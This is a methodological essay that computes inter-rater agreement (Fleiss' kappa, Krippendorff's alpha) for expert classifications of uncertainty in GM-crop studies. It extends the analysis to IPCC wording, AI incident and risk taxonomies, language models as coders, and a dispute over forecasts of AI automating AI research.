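The results changed his mind about the purpose of the matrix. He had at first believed that, with good enough definitions, analysts could identify the deeper levels of uncertainty in one absolute way and describe them in words that everyone understood. By the end, he called this belief "rather naive" and thought that people would always see uncertainty from different perspectives, which an assessment could only make visible. He added that other ways of arranging the concepts could be just as legitimate, even though this one had seemed intuitive to its authors.

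His two studies do not quite prove this, because the twelve participants first met the concepts in an interview, and people trained in a classification may use it more consistently. Krayer von Krauss expected that experts would eventually receive training, and he reported that the Dutch environmental assessment agency was already providing it. But Walker and colleagues also wanted the matrix to help analysts communicate with policymakers and the public, most of whom will never be trained to use it. If specialists struggled with the terms even with an interviewer to explain them, an ordinary reader of a report is unlikely to do better.

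### Did the exercise expose neglected uncertainties?

Krayer von Krauss defended the exercise, arguing that it got experts to think about a wide range of uncertainties and revealed their differences. The official risk assessments showed much less variety of opinion than his interviews did. *Elicitation of expert judgments of uncertainty in the risk assessment* (Krayer von Krauss, Casman and Small, 2004) lists three problems that assessments of these crops left out: contamination of seed lots, effects on markets, and the possible loss of the benefits of another herbicide, glyphosate.

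The glyphosate problem illustrates what the interviews could uncover. In North America, farmers could use glufosinate only on canola, which they typically planted every third year. In the years between, other herbicides would kill most of the glufosinate-tolerant volunteers. But many farmers cleared their fields with glyphosate before sowing any crop in spring. Canola that tolerated glyphosate would survive this, so farmers would have to add a second herbicide, which would cost more and could make it harder to farm without ploughing. APHIS had assessed the glufosinate-tolerant crop by itself, and the experts saw the problem only when they considered how farmers used different crops and herbicides together.

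The interviews also revealed that scientists knew too little about whether canola would form lasting hybrids with wild plants and about what happened to the tolerance genes in soil. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* later cited these gaps as an example of how interviews can reveal recognised ignorance. Yet in their ratings on the level scale, none of the same experts seemed concerned about unknown outcomes.

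It is hard to tell how much the matrix helped the experts identify the new problems. They raised these problems while commenting on the diagram or answering questions about assumptions and surprises. Krayer von Krauss wrote those questions with the matrix in mind, and its column for recognised ignorance is a good reason to ask about surprises. But he did not interview a second group without the matrix, and an interviewer who had never heard of it could have asked much the same questions.

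In the silencing study, the two EcoNexus representatives, who had not considered themselves expert enough to take part formally, gave a detailed warning. Scientists can protect a plant from a virus by inserting one of the virus's genes, which the plant then silences. Safety tests on such a plant would find little or no viral protein. If the silencing later failed, the plant could make much more of the protein, and the tests would no longer apply. Krayer von Krauss asked two of the experts about this scenario. They found it plausible but doubted that it would harm anyone, because ordinary fruit and vegetables probably contain many viruses already.

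He also argued that vague terms can be an advantage in public decisions, because people have to discuss what they mean by words such as "likely" and "ignorance". He had questioned the experts individually, so his studies did not test whether such a discussion would help. He proposed trying the matrix with focus groups next, though he warned that pride and differences in status could affect what people said.

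## How far those experts agreed, calculated from their answers

Krayer von Krauss called his experts' answers diverse, but he did not calculate how far they agreed in his thesis. The agreement figures below for his two studies are new calculations from the tables he printed. For both studies, he reported how many experts attributed each uncertainty mainly to variability and how many to lack of knowledge. He also printed the individual scores for level in the transgene silencing study, but he published only summaries of the canola experts' level ratings, which are not enough to calculate a coefficient.

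### Counting pairs

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two experts who answered the same question chose the same tag. For example, seven canola experts classified the nature of the uncertainty about whether the crop could cross with its wild relatives. Two chose variability and five chose lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Seven experts make 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs. The two who chose variability make one agreeing pair, and the five who chose epistemic uncertainty make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10. So 11 of the 21 pairs agree, or 0.52, which means that two of these experts picked at random are almost as likely to disagree as to agree, even though five of the seven chose the same tag.

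The table gives the same calculation for all seven items. Some have fewer than seven votes because experts could decline questions outside their field.

| Item in the canola study | Variability | Epistemic | Agreeing pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of processes | 3 | 3 | 6 of 15 | 0.40 |
| Choice of parameters | 5 | 1 | 10 of 15 | 0.67 |
| Weed and crop management | 6 | 1 | 15 of 21 | 0.71 |
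| Crossing with wild relatives | 2 | 5 | 11 of 21 | 0.52 |
| Seed bank | 4 | 2 | 7 of 15 | 0.47 |
| Fitness | 2 | 5 | 11 of 21 | 0.52 |
| Sensitivity to other weed control | 3 | 2 | 4 of 10 | 0.40 |

The average agreement was 0.53. The experts agreed most about how farmers manage weeds and crops, which six of the seven attributed to variability. Krayer von Krauss thought this made sense because human behaviour is known to vary a great deal.

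### Allowing for chance

An agreement of 0.53 means little by itself, because people choosing between two tags by coin toss would agree half the time. With more categories, they would agree less often. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, had four pathologists examine the same 50 breast cancer biopsies. The pathologists agreed 96 per cent of the time when they grouped samples by oestrogen receptor, but only 10 per cent on the rate at which cells were multiplying. A rate can take many values, so these two percentages don't fairly compare how well the pathologists did.

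Fleiss' kappa, which Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, corrects for this:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P* is the average agreement between pairs of experts, and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The denominator, 1 − *P*ₑ, is the largest possible improvement over chance, and kappa is the share of that improvement the experts achieved.

The canola experts cast 44 votes, 25 for variability and 19 for epistemic. If the votes had nothing to do with the items, two of them would match with probability

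*P*ₑ = (25/44)² + (19/44)² = 0.509

This gives κ = (0.528 − 0.509) / (1 − 0.509), or about 0.04. The experts did barely better than chance.

This calculation breaks a requirement of Fleiss' kappa, that every item have the same number of votes. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls kappa unsuitable when answers are missing. The usual remedy is to drop every incomplete item, which here would leave three of the seven and raise kappa to 0.17. In simulations by Zapf and colleagues, this biased kappa by more than 20 per cent when half the answers were missing. Krippendorff's alpha, which can use every item with at least two answers, was biased by less than 1 per cent. However, their simulated answers were missing at random, whereas the canola experts skipped questions they felt unqualified to answer.

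### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff developed alpha for content analysis, in which several people sort texts or images into categories. It compares disagreements instead of agreements:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives general formulas for both. For two tags they reduce to

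*D*ₒ = (2/*n*) × the sum over all items of *ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1)

*D*ₑ = 2*AB* / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Here *a* and *b* are the votes for each tag on one item, *A* and *B* are the totals for each tag over all items, and *n* is the total number of votes. The item about wild relatives contributes 2 × 5 / 6, or 1.67, to the sum, and all seven items together contribute 10.23. So

*D*ₒ = 2 × 10.23 / 44 = 0.465

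*D*ₑ = 2 × 25 × 19 / (44 × 43) = 0.502

and α is 1 − 0.465/0.502, or 0.07. Alpha differs a little from kappa because it gives more weight to items with more votes and adjusts the chance figure for the small number of votes.

*Assessing Questionable and Responsible Research Practices in Psychology Master's Theses* uses the customary thresholds for alpha, under which 0.8 is good and 0.667 is acceptable. The canola experts' votes, at 0.07, fall far below both. With votes divided about as evenly as theirs, roughly five pairs in six would have to agree for alpha to reach 0.667. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, add that it is not enough to beat chance. A researcher who wants to rely on the data needs to know whether the remaining disagreement is tolerable, and it may not be even when alpha is well above zero.

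Zapf and colleagues warn against applying general cut-offs mechanically, because coefficients depend on how common each category is. Suppose twelve scientists tag ten uncertainties, and on every item eleven choose epistemic and one chooses variability. Then 83 per cent of pairs agree, yet alpha is −0.08, because nearly every vote is for the same tag and two votes drawn at random would match about as often. The low alpha would mean that the scientists' votes did not distinguish one item from another, not that the scientists were deeply divided. Alpha could be low for this reason with the Norwegian vaccine scientists, who described most of their uncertainty as gaps in knowledge. This does not explain the canola result, because those experts used both tags often.

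### The nature votes on gene silencing

The five silencing experts voted on the nature of 13 items: the whole diagram of causes, three parts of it that Krayer von Krauss called sub-models, and nine individual components.

| Split of votes | Items |
|---|---|
| 3 epistemic, 2 variability | Whole diagram; all three sub-models; RNA-DNA interactions |
| 3 variability, 2 epistemic | Small interfering RNA; histone modification; DNA methylation |
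| 4 epistemic, 1 variability | Inverted repeats; direct repeats; DNA-DNA interactions |
| 4 variability, 1 epistemic | Double-stranded or aberrant RNA |
| 4 epistemic, 0 variability | Recognition factors |

Average agreement is 0.51. The experts cast 26 votes for variability and 38 for epistemic uncertainty. Observed disagreement (*D*ₒ) is 0.500, and the disagreement expected by chance (*D*ₑ) is 0.490. Alpha is therefore −0.02, so the experts disagreed very slightly more than would be expected by chance.

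On the twelve items that all five experts answered, they split three to two eight times and four to one four times, and were never unanimous. Five people voting by tossing fair coins would have produced almost the same pattern, with an average of 7.5 splits of three to two, 3.75 splits of four to one, and 0.75 unanimous votes.

The experts could have produced this result without guessing. If two of them always attributed uncertainty to variability and three always attributed it to lack of knowledge, each for a considered reason, they would split three to two on every item. The thesis gives only the totals for each item, so readers cannot tell whether the same experts voted together each time.

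The votes are weak grounds for spending money on research. Krayer von Krauss took the two five-to-two votes in the canola study, on wild relatives and on fitness, as a sign that more research could reduce those uncertainties. Seven tossed coins will split at least that unevenly, in either direction, 45 per cent of the time. He also thought further research was unlikely to reduce the uncertainty about double-stranded or aberrant RNA much, because four of the five experts had attributed it to variability. Five coins will split at least four to one, in either direction, 37.5 per cent of the time. He may have been right about all three uncertainties, but another panel of the same size could easily have voted the other way.

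### Scores for level

The silencing experts scored the level of uncertainty in each component from 0 to 5. A 1 and a 2 are closer than a 1 and a 4, so treating the scores as unrelated categories would overstate the disagreement. Alpha can instead weight each disagreement by the square of the difference between the scores. In Krippendorff's worked example, the same answers give an alpha of 0.74 when he treats the numbers as unrelated categories and 0.85 when he weights disagreements this way.

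For scores like these, the formula is equivalent to

α = 1 − (average variance within an item) / (variance of all the scores together)

where items with more scores count for proportionately more. The five scores for small interfering RNA, a molecule involved in silencing, were 0, 1, 1, 1 and 4. Their mean is 1.4, and their squared distances from it add up to 9.2. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of scores, gives a variance of 2.3. The average for all nine components is 1.10, while the 44 scores taken together have a variance of 1.93. Alpha is 1 − 1.10/1.93, or 0.43.

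The experts agreed much more on the level of the components than on their nature, but their agreement on level was still below the 0.667 threshold. They agreed less on the structure of the diagram. They scored the whole diagram and each of its three sub-models on three criteria, and alpha for these twelve items is −0.16. This is partly because the items' average scores all lie between 1.7 and 2.4, which left little difference between items for the experts to agree about.

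### One expert's effect on the result

The thesis lists the scores each component received without identifying who gave them, and the scores each expert gave without identifying the components. Combining the two lists recovers most of the missing information. The fifth expert gave four components a score of 4. Only four components received any 4s, so these must be the same four. Similar reasoning identifies the rest of the fifth expert's scores.

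| Component | Other experts' scores | Fifth expert | Average | Tag in the thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted repeats | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 3 | 1.0 | Statistical |
| Double-stranded or aberrant RNA | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.0 | Statistical |
| DNA methylation | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 1.0 | Statistical |
| Small interfering RNA | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.4 | Statistical |
| Histone modification | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.6 | Statistical |
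| Direct repeats | 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3 | 3 | 2.2 | Scenario |
| RNA-DNA interactions | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 3 | 2.2 | Scenario |
| DNA-DNA interactions | 3, 3, 4, 4.5 | 4 | 3.7 | Scenario |
| Recognition factors | 3, 4, 4 | 4 | 3.75 | Identified ignorance |

The fifth expert's listed answers fit the component scores exactly but do not match the printed average of 3.6, so the printed average must be wrong. The only other discrepancy is a 1 missing from the third expert's list.

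Without the fifth expert, alpha for the components rises from 0.43 to 0.77, which is above the threshold. Removing any one of the others lowers it to between 0.34 and 0.39. So the other four experts agreed fairly well on how much scientists knew about each component, and most of the disagreement was between them and the fifth.

The figure of 0.77 is unsuitable as the reliability of the level scale, because the expert who disagreed most was removed after the answers were known. That expert may also have been right. But reporting only 0.43 would suggest that the group was moderately divided throughout, whereas on histone modification, for example, four experts gave the same score and the fifth gave one three points higher.

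### What the averages hide

Krayer von Krauss based the tags on average scores, so small interfering RNA and DNA methylation both became "statistical". The experts disagreed more about small interfering RNA, which they scored from 0 to 4, than about DNA methylation, which they scored from 0 to 2.

The thesis doesn't state the boundaries between tags, but it tags every average up to 1.6 as statistical, those from 1.9 to 3.7 as scenario, and 3.75 as identified ignorance. No individual score falls in the gaps between these ranges, so the same boundaries can be used to tag each expert's own scores. Three of the five experts scored DNA-DNA interactions at 4 or more, which would be identified ignorance, but the average was 3.7, so the thesis tags these interactions as scenario uncertainty.

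Alpha for level falls to 0.27 if these individual tags replace the scores and every mismatch counts equally. This calculation treats a score of 0 as statistical, although the scale calls it determinism. Some of the drop comes from treating near misses as full disagreements. But readers of a completed matrix see only the tags, and two experts who scored the same uncertainty at 3 and 4 would fill in different columns.

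### How much weight the figures can bear

Twelve experts and a few dozen items are too few for precise estimates, but the results for nature do not depend on any single item. When any one item is left out, alpha stays between 0.03 and 0.11 for canola and between −0.07 and 0.00 for silencing. The silencing experts also split the same way on the whole diagram and all three sub-models, which suggests that some of them may have given one answer four times. Counting those four items as one raises alpha to 0.05, which is still close to chance.

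The question about nature also required experts to say which source of uncertainty was *predominant*, whereas Walker and colleagues let an analyst record both. If one expert thinks an uncertainty is 55 per cent variability and another thinks it is 45 per cent, they almost agree but must give opposite answers. The forced choice can therefore make agreement look lower than it is. But anyone using the classification to decide whether to fund research needs to know which source matters more, so the question does test one of the matrix's intended uses.

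These interviews also did not meet Hayes and Krippendorff's standards for a reliability test, which call for common instructions, observers who work independently, items that do not depend on one another, and a roughly random sample of items. Krayer von Krauss gave his experts the same explanations, but he chose the items because they mattered to the case, and several were parts of others. Hayes and Krippendorff also want observers to be common enough that other researchers can find more. In content analysis, researchers can train more students to read the same newspapers, but leading specialists on gene silencing are much rarer, and each knows different experiments. Even perfectly trained experts could therefore give different tags because they had seen different evidence.

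The experts did not choose locations, so the low alpha for nature and the better result for level are not evidence of whether analysts would agree on location, such as whether to file an uncertainty under context or model structure.

### Why a coefficient cannot explain a disagreement

Alpha depends only on the experts' answers, not on their reasons. The five-to-two vote on whether canola crosses with its wild relatives could reflect different readings of "variability" or different opinions of the experiments, and alpha would be 0.07 in either case.

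The fifth silencing expert's scores raise the same problem. If this expert tended to score everything about three points higher than other people, that would explain the 4 for histone modification, but not the 0 for DNA methylation, which the others scored 1 or 2. A real difference of scientific opinion is therefore more plausible, but the question was also unclear. Krayer von Krauss asked how well the experts could "attribute a value" to each component, but histone modification is a process rather than a quantity. One expert might have considered whether it happens at all, and another how much happens in a particular plant.

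Unclear categories lower the agreement score and also make the experts' votes hard to interpret. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns that unreliable data leave researchers unsure of what they are analysing. If some experts took "variability" to mean differences between fields and others took it to mean anything that research cannot predict, a count of their votes combines answers to two different questions.

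To find the cause of a disagreement, researchers have to examine why people answered individual items as they did. The coders in the study of psychology theses mostly agreed very well, with alphas of 0.84 or more on nearly every question. One exception was whether a thesis reported an effect size, a measure of how large a result is. The coders agreed on 83 per cent of the theses, but alpha was only 0.66. This seemed to be mainly because some coders counted a correlation as an effect size and others did not. When they counted the results that bore on the main hypothesis, they agreed exactly on only 45.8 per cent of the theses, yet alpha was slightly higher, at 0.68. Readers could not tell from these similar coefficients that a rule about correlations could fix much of the disagreement over effect sizes.

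## Agreement among coders of climate findings and AI risks

Krayer von Krauss's experts agreed little better than chance on the nature of an uncertainty and moderately on its level, but only twelve people took part in his two studies. Other researchers have collected many more judgements about climate change and AI, using different categories. Their agreement figures do not directly measure the matrix's reliability, but they suggest which judgements people can make consistently and what preparation helps.

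### Words for uncertainty in climate reports

Since 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has given its authors guidance on describing uncertainty. Authors can use terms with fixed meanings to state how likely a finding is. For example, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent. They can also rate their confidence in the finding on a five-point scale that reflects the quality of the evidence and how far researchers agree.

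The two scales are easy to confuse. One IPCC report said that Arctic sea ice had "very likely" shrunk in every month of the year between 1979 and 2018. This could be the authors' overall judgement or the result of one statistical analysis that they do not fully trust. In interviews about two 2019 reports, most IPCC authors favoured the second reading, but one said that the two scales expressed similar levels of trust in practice.

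A team writing about glaciers had numerical projections for the next century but considered the models behind them relatively simple, so it reported medium confidence and avoided the likelihood terms. One author admitted that the team had not always done this and was unsure whether it should. Analysts using the matrix face a similar choice when they doubt a model that gives probabilities, as with Walker's fire alarms.

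Usage also varies by field. In the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, 71 per cent of the likelihood terms were in a single chapter, and 42 per cent of the report's authors with a background in the IPCC's physical science group worked on that chapter. This may reflect different evidence as well as different habits, since physical scientists more often have numerical results from models. The chapter teams were also describing different findings, so an agreement coefficient cannot be calculated from their use of the terms. The report's authors blamed inconsistent usage on tight deadlines and too little training, and some teams added the terms only after they had written the text.

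Readers have even more trouble. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news summary, describes a survey of 10,000 people in 24 countries in which only 27 per cent interpreted the likelihood terms as the IPCC meant them. People tended to read high probabilities as lower than intended and low probabilities as higher. This rose to 40 per cent when the researchers supplied the numerical ranges. Budescu (2016), one of the researchers, proposed that the IPCC print a range beside each term and let authors narrow it where the data allow, for example to "likely (65%–75%)". Printing definitions beside the matrix's tags would probably help readers too, but most people in the survey misread the IPCC's terms even when given the ranges.

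Some of the wording also gives a false impression of disagreement. *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025) reports a University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 people in the UK, in which certain IPCC terms made people think scientists disagreed. A policymaker who sees "scenario uncertainty" in a completed matrix might likewise conclude that the experts disagree, even if they all chose that tag.

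### AI risk classifications without agreement figures

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, classify AI risks in a way that resembles the matrix. By 2026 they had collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. They code each risk on three dimensions: whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system's release. Each dimension also has an "other" category.

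These categories can overlap, even though they look simpler than the matrix's. Suppose a company releases a chatbot without testing it, and the chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice. A coder could attribute the harm to the company's decision or to the chatbot's answer, or choose "other" because the harm depended on both. Slattery and colleagues assigned "other" to about a fifth of the risks they coded because the cause was ambiguous or involved an interaction between people and AI.

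One reviewer coded each risk and consulted the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues report no agreement figure for this coding and recommend that future work test it with outside coders. In a trial, two reviewers agreed on whether to include 21 of 23 records, but deciding whether a document lists AI risks is a different task from deciding what causes each risk.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, hosts two well-known classifications. The one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes the harm, and Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) describes what the system was for, how it worked and why it failed. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give no agreement figure for either. They say that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced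 the variation between CSET annotators but did not remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. They also found it inherently difficult to tell whether an intangible harm had definitely occurred.

When information is missing, GMF lets annotators suggest a cause without presenting it as a fact, because they mark each entry as "known" or "potential". *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) describes an early trial on 41 incidents in which 51 per cent of the entries were "potential". The matrix has no such marker, so an analyst who is sure of a tag and one who is guessing make the same entry.

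### Studies that measured agreement

Some projects report almost perfect agreement. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), two authors separately classified 1,060 harms reported in the news and reached an alpha of 0.97. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an outside engineer sorted 20 incidents involving AI systems and agreed on every one. Perfect agreement on 20 incidents could be partly luck, though, because two people who would disagree on one incident in ten would still match on all 20 about 12 per cent of the time.

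For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), two annotators worked through 100 reports of problems with AI coding assistants together. They then coded new reports separately and matched the first author's codes almost perfectly. Training can produce close agreement, but this test measured how well the annotators had learned one person's reading of the categories. Annotators who trained with someone else might have learned a different reading.

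Agreement was lower in other projects. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four people sorted 87 requirements of the EU's AI Act into three categories, with an overall kappa of 0.69. Kappa for individual pairs of raters and individual categories ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024), three of its authors described five AI security incidents using a reporting form they had helped to design. Their average agreement was 0.71 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of tags that coders share divided by the number of different tags they use altogether. This index does not correct for chance agreement, so it is not comparable with kappa.

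*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.74 between two experts who labelled 2,285 incidents from news reports. The experts started from labels suggested by a language model, which may have raised the kappa. For example, suppose two experts working from scratch would agree on half the incidents when choosing among four equally common categories. Kappa would be (0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.33. If both experts instead accepted a model's labels without much thought for 70 per cent of the incidents, and agreed on half the rest, they would agree on 85 per cent in total. Kappa would rise to 0.80, although the experts would understand the categories no better.

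| Study | Coders | Items | Categories | How they worked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* | 2 authors | 1,060 reported harms | Risk types drawn from government and company policies | Separately | Alpha 0.97 |
| *Evaluation Blindness* | Author and 1 engineer | 20 incidents | 6 classes | Engineer did not see the author's labels | Kappa 1.00 |
| *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* | 2 annotators, each compared with the first author | 30 and 39 problem reports | Types of safety failure | Trained together on 100 reports | Kappa 0.93 and 1.00 |
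| Zhang and colleagues | 2 experts | 2,285 incidents | Risk level, cause and subject area | Followed guidelines and reviewed a model's labels | Kappa 0.74 |
| *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* | 4 raters | 87 legal requirements | 3 classes | Separately | Kappa 0.69 |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 3 authors | 5 security incidents | Open answers on a reporting form | Used a form revised after a trial on 16 incidents | Jaccard 0.71 |

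The table cannot be used to rank the classifications because the projects differ in their coders, items and statistics. Comparing the same people's answers to different questions is more informative. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026), three annotators judged language models' responses to requests. On a yes-or-no question about something explicit in the response, kappa for the three pairs of annotators was between 0.74 and 0.82. It fell to between 0.16 and 0.50 on a five-point scale, and to between 0.08 and 0.25 when they scored intent across five fields. The task was not about uncertainty, but it shows that the same people can agree well on one question and much less on another.

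Coders can apparently apply some interpretive categories fairly consistently, including signs of an emotional state. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which concerns people's relationships with AI companions, reports an alpha of 0.79 for emotional dependence on the AI and 0.71 for sharing one's private life with it. Annotators agreed more often on the second category, which one might expect to be easier to spot (92.5 per cent of the time against 82.4), but its alpha was lower because alpha corrects for chance agreement.

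### Deciding what counts as one incident

Most of these tests gave coders a finished list of items. Editors of incident databases have to make the list first, and can do so in very different ways. Paeth and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for every family. When it began and ended is also hard to say.

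Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, had the same problem when they counted cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD's incident monitor, but three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general trends.

They recommend writing the question in a fixed form before counting anything: who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harm counts, and over what period. Analysts could do something similar before they fill in the matrix. For example, they might rewrite "uncertainty about AI and jobs" as "how many American office jobs AI will eliminate by 2030". They might still choose different tags, but they would be tagging the same question.

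### Language models as coders

A language model can classify thousands of incidents quickly, but it does not always agree with people. Bieringer and colleagues found that ChatGPT's overlap with their human coders was about 0.55, compared with 0.71 among the humans. In *LITMUS* (2026), which describes a system for writing summaries of AI risks, a model's judgements of relevance had an agreement coefficient of 0.552 with the majority view of three people. Mengesha and colleagues had a better result on two questions about incidents, where their model differed from people no more than people differed from one another. They warn that the test was too small to provide strong statistical evidence.

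Language models' agreement with experts varied with the type of question too. Zhang and colleagues compared labels from five versions of language models with their experts' final labels. The models correctly identified whether a risk arose before or after release in 91 to 94 per cent of cases, but matched the experts' risk level, on a four-level scale from the EU's AI Act, in only 50 to 54 per cent. The timing figures may overstate the models' ability. The model with the highest accuracy on timing scored only 0.34 on F1, a measure that can expose poor performance on rare categories, so it may have done well mainly by choosing the most common answer.

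These results depend on the model and will soon be out of date. Even a better model could not fully resolve disagreement between people, because no single label can match two experts who label an incident differently.

Some projects check a model only against itself or other models. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), a model classified each incident three times, and the researchers kept categories that appeared at least twice. Repeating the classification measures internal consistency, as the poker-chip test did for Krayer von Krauss's experts. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models vote on 6,639 incidents. Disagreement among them helps flag ambiguous cases, but all three could make the same mistake.

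*When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) found that different instructions to a model produced similar totals for each label. Similar totals can hide disagreement about individual items. If one coder tags incidents A and B as "human" and C and D as "AI", and another does the reverse, their totals are identical although they disagree on every incident.

### What helped coders agree

None of these studies isolated the effect of one kind of preparation, so the comparison can only suggest what works. Practising on shared examples has the best support. Coders in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* did this before achieving nearly perfect scores, and IPCC authors asked for more of it. The canola and silencing experts had little chance to practise before rating.

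A written guide probably helps most when it settles borderline cases. In *Evaluation Blindness*, some incidents involved invented legal citations, which a coder could classify by their cause (the model's error) or their consequence (legal liability). Both coders chose the consequence, but another pair might not have without a rule. A guide for the matrix could specify whether doubt about where to draw a system's boundary belongs under context or model structure.

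Coders also agree more easily when there are fewer categories, but a coarser scale can hide a real disagreement. The 2003 levels do this when two planners differ over which future is more likely.

Discussion can resolve misunderstandings, but coders should record their separate answers first. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) had two people separately code 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children, and calculated agreement from their answers before any discussion. Analysts who use the matrix could also keep their first tags and then discuss the differences.

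### From incidents to uncertainty

None of these AI studies asked people to apply the matrix. A direct test would have several analysts separately tag the same dispute about an AI risk and explain their choices. High agreement on incidents is weak evidence that analysts would agree in such a test, because the coders of an incident all read the same report, which often contains the answer.

Suppose a report describes an AI agent that accidentally deleted a company's customer records. Two coders can easily agree that an AI system caused the loss, unintentionally and after its release. But they may disagree about how uncertain similar losses next year are. One may think the company's records of past failures give a usable probability, and tag the uncertainty as statistical. The other may expect new models to fail in ways nobody has listed, and choose recognised ignorance. They may also disagree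 about the uncertainty's nature, depending on what they think research could predict. The coders cannot settle either question from the report, because the answers depend on what else each of them knows and believes.

The coders in Bieringer and colleagues' study had to make one such judgement, about whether an incident could also affect other AI systems. They disagreed on this, among other points, and the researchers knew of no standard procedure for deciding it.

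A stricter guide could make the matrix's tags more consistent by tying them to the text. Analysts might choose "statistical" whenever a forecaster gives a probability, and "scenario" whenever she lists outcomes without one. Slattery and colleagues similarly code each risk as its source presents it. Analysts would probably agree very well under such a rule, but they could then tag an overconfident forecast as "statistical" just because it includes a probability.

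## One AI forecasting dispute classified in several defensible ways

On 10 November 2026, two groups of researchers published very different accounts of how AI will change the world. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI will probably take over AI research in 2027. Three other researchers argued that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit AI's effects more than the technology will. The dispute is a good test for the matrix because it involves data, models, institutions and values.

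The illustration below uses two invented analysts, Clara and Hugo. Clara finds the AI Futures Project's forecasts convincing and Hugo does not. Their tags show what the 2003 definitions permit, but are not evidence of how often real analysts would disagree.

### The two positions

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out the AI Futures Project's forecast. Its main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had sent staff to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate.

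They forecast two milestones. A *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR) exists when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. A *top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. All six authors think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They give TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. They want the industry to pause and governments to reach an international agreement, because companies are not on track to make a SAR share human aims.

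Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but object that most tests of it use tasks with easily checked answers. In their own first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat these tests with better models.

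Kapoor and colleagues mainly argue that AI may speed up drug discovery in the laboratory, but clinical trials outside it would still take years. They still take AI's effects seriously and want to know whether trials could become faster, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations. They also think society should invest more in its ability to withstand harm from AI, which they consider the most neglected defence.

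Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) had already described the two groups' differences in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written jointly with members of the AI Futures Project. One side expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with progress accelerating once AI automated AI research. The other expected gradual improvement from year to year, as with earlier technologies.

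### Splitting the dispute into claims

Suppose Clara and Hugo start with the broad claim that AI will transform society within a few years. Both could reasonably put it under outcomes, call it scenario uncertainty and mark both natures. They would agree on every tag, even though Clara expects the transformation and Hugo doesn't.

More precise claims reveal more of the disagreement:

1. AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate.
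2. If nobody deliberately slows development, a company will have a SAR by the end of 2027.
3. A company that has a SAR will have TED-AI within a year.
4. Five years after TED-AI arrives, developing a new drug in the United States will take half as long as it did in 2026.

The deadlines in claims 3 and 4 are invented, because nobody can check a claim that AI will do something "quickly".

The 35 to 65 per cent forecast combines two steps, the arrival of a SAR and the move from a SAR to TED-AI. If TED-AI can't arrive without a SAR, its chance of arriving before 2028 is the chance that a SAR arrives before 2028 multiplied by the chance that TED-AI then follows before that date. One forecaster might give these steps 80 and 60 per cent, while another gives them 60 and 80. Both would report a 48 per cent chance of TED-AI, although they disagree about each step.

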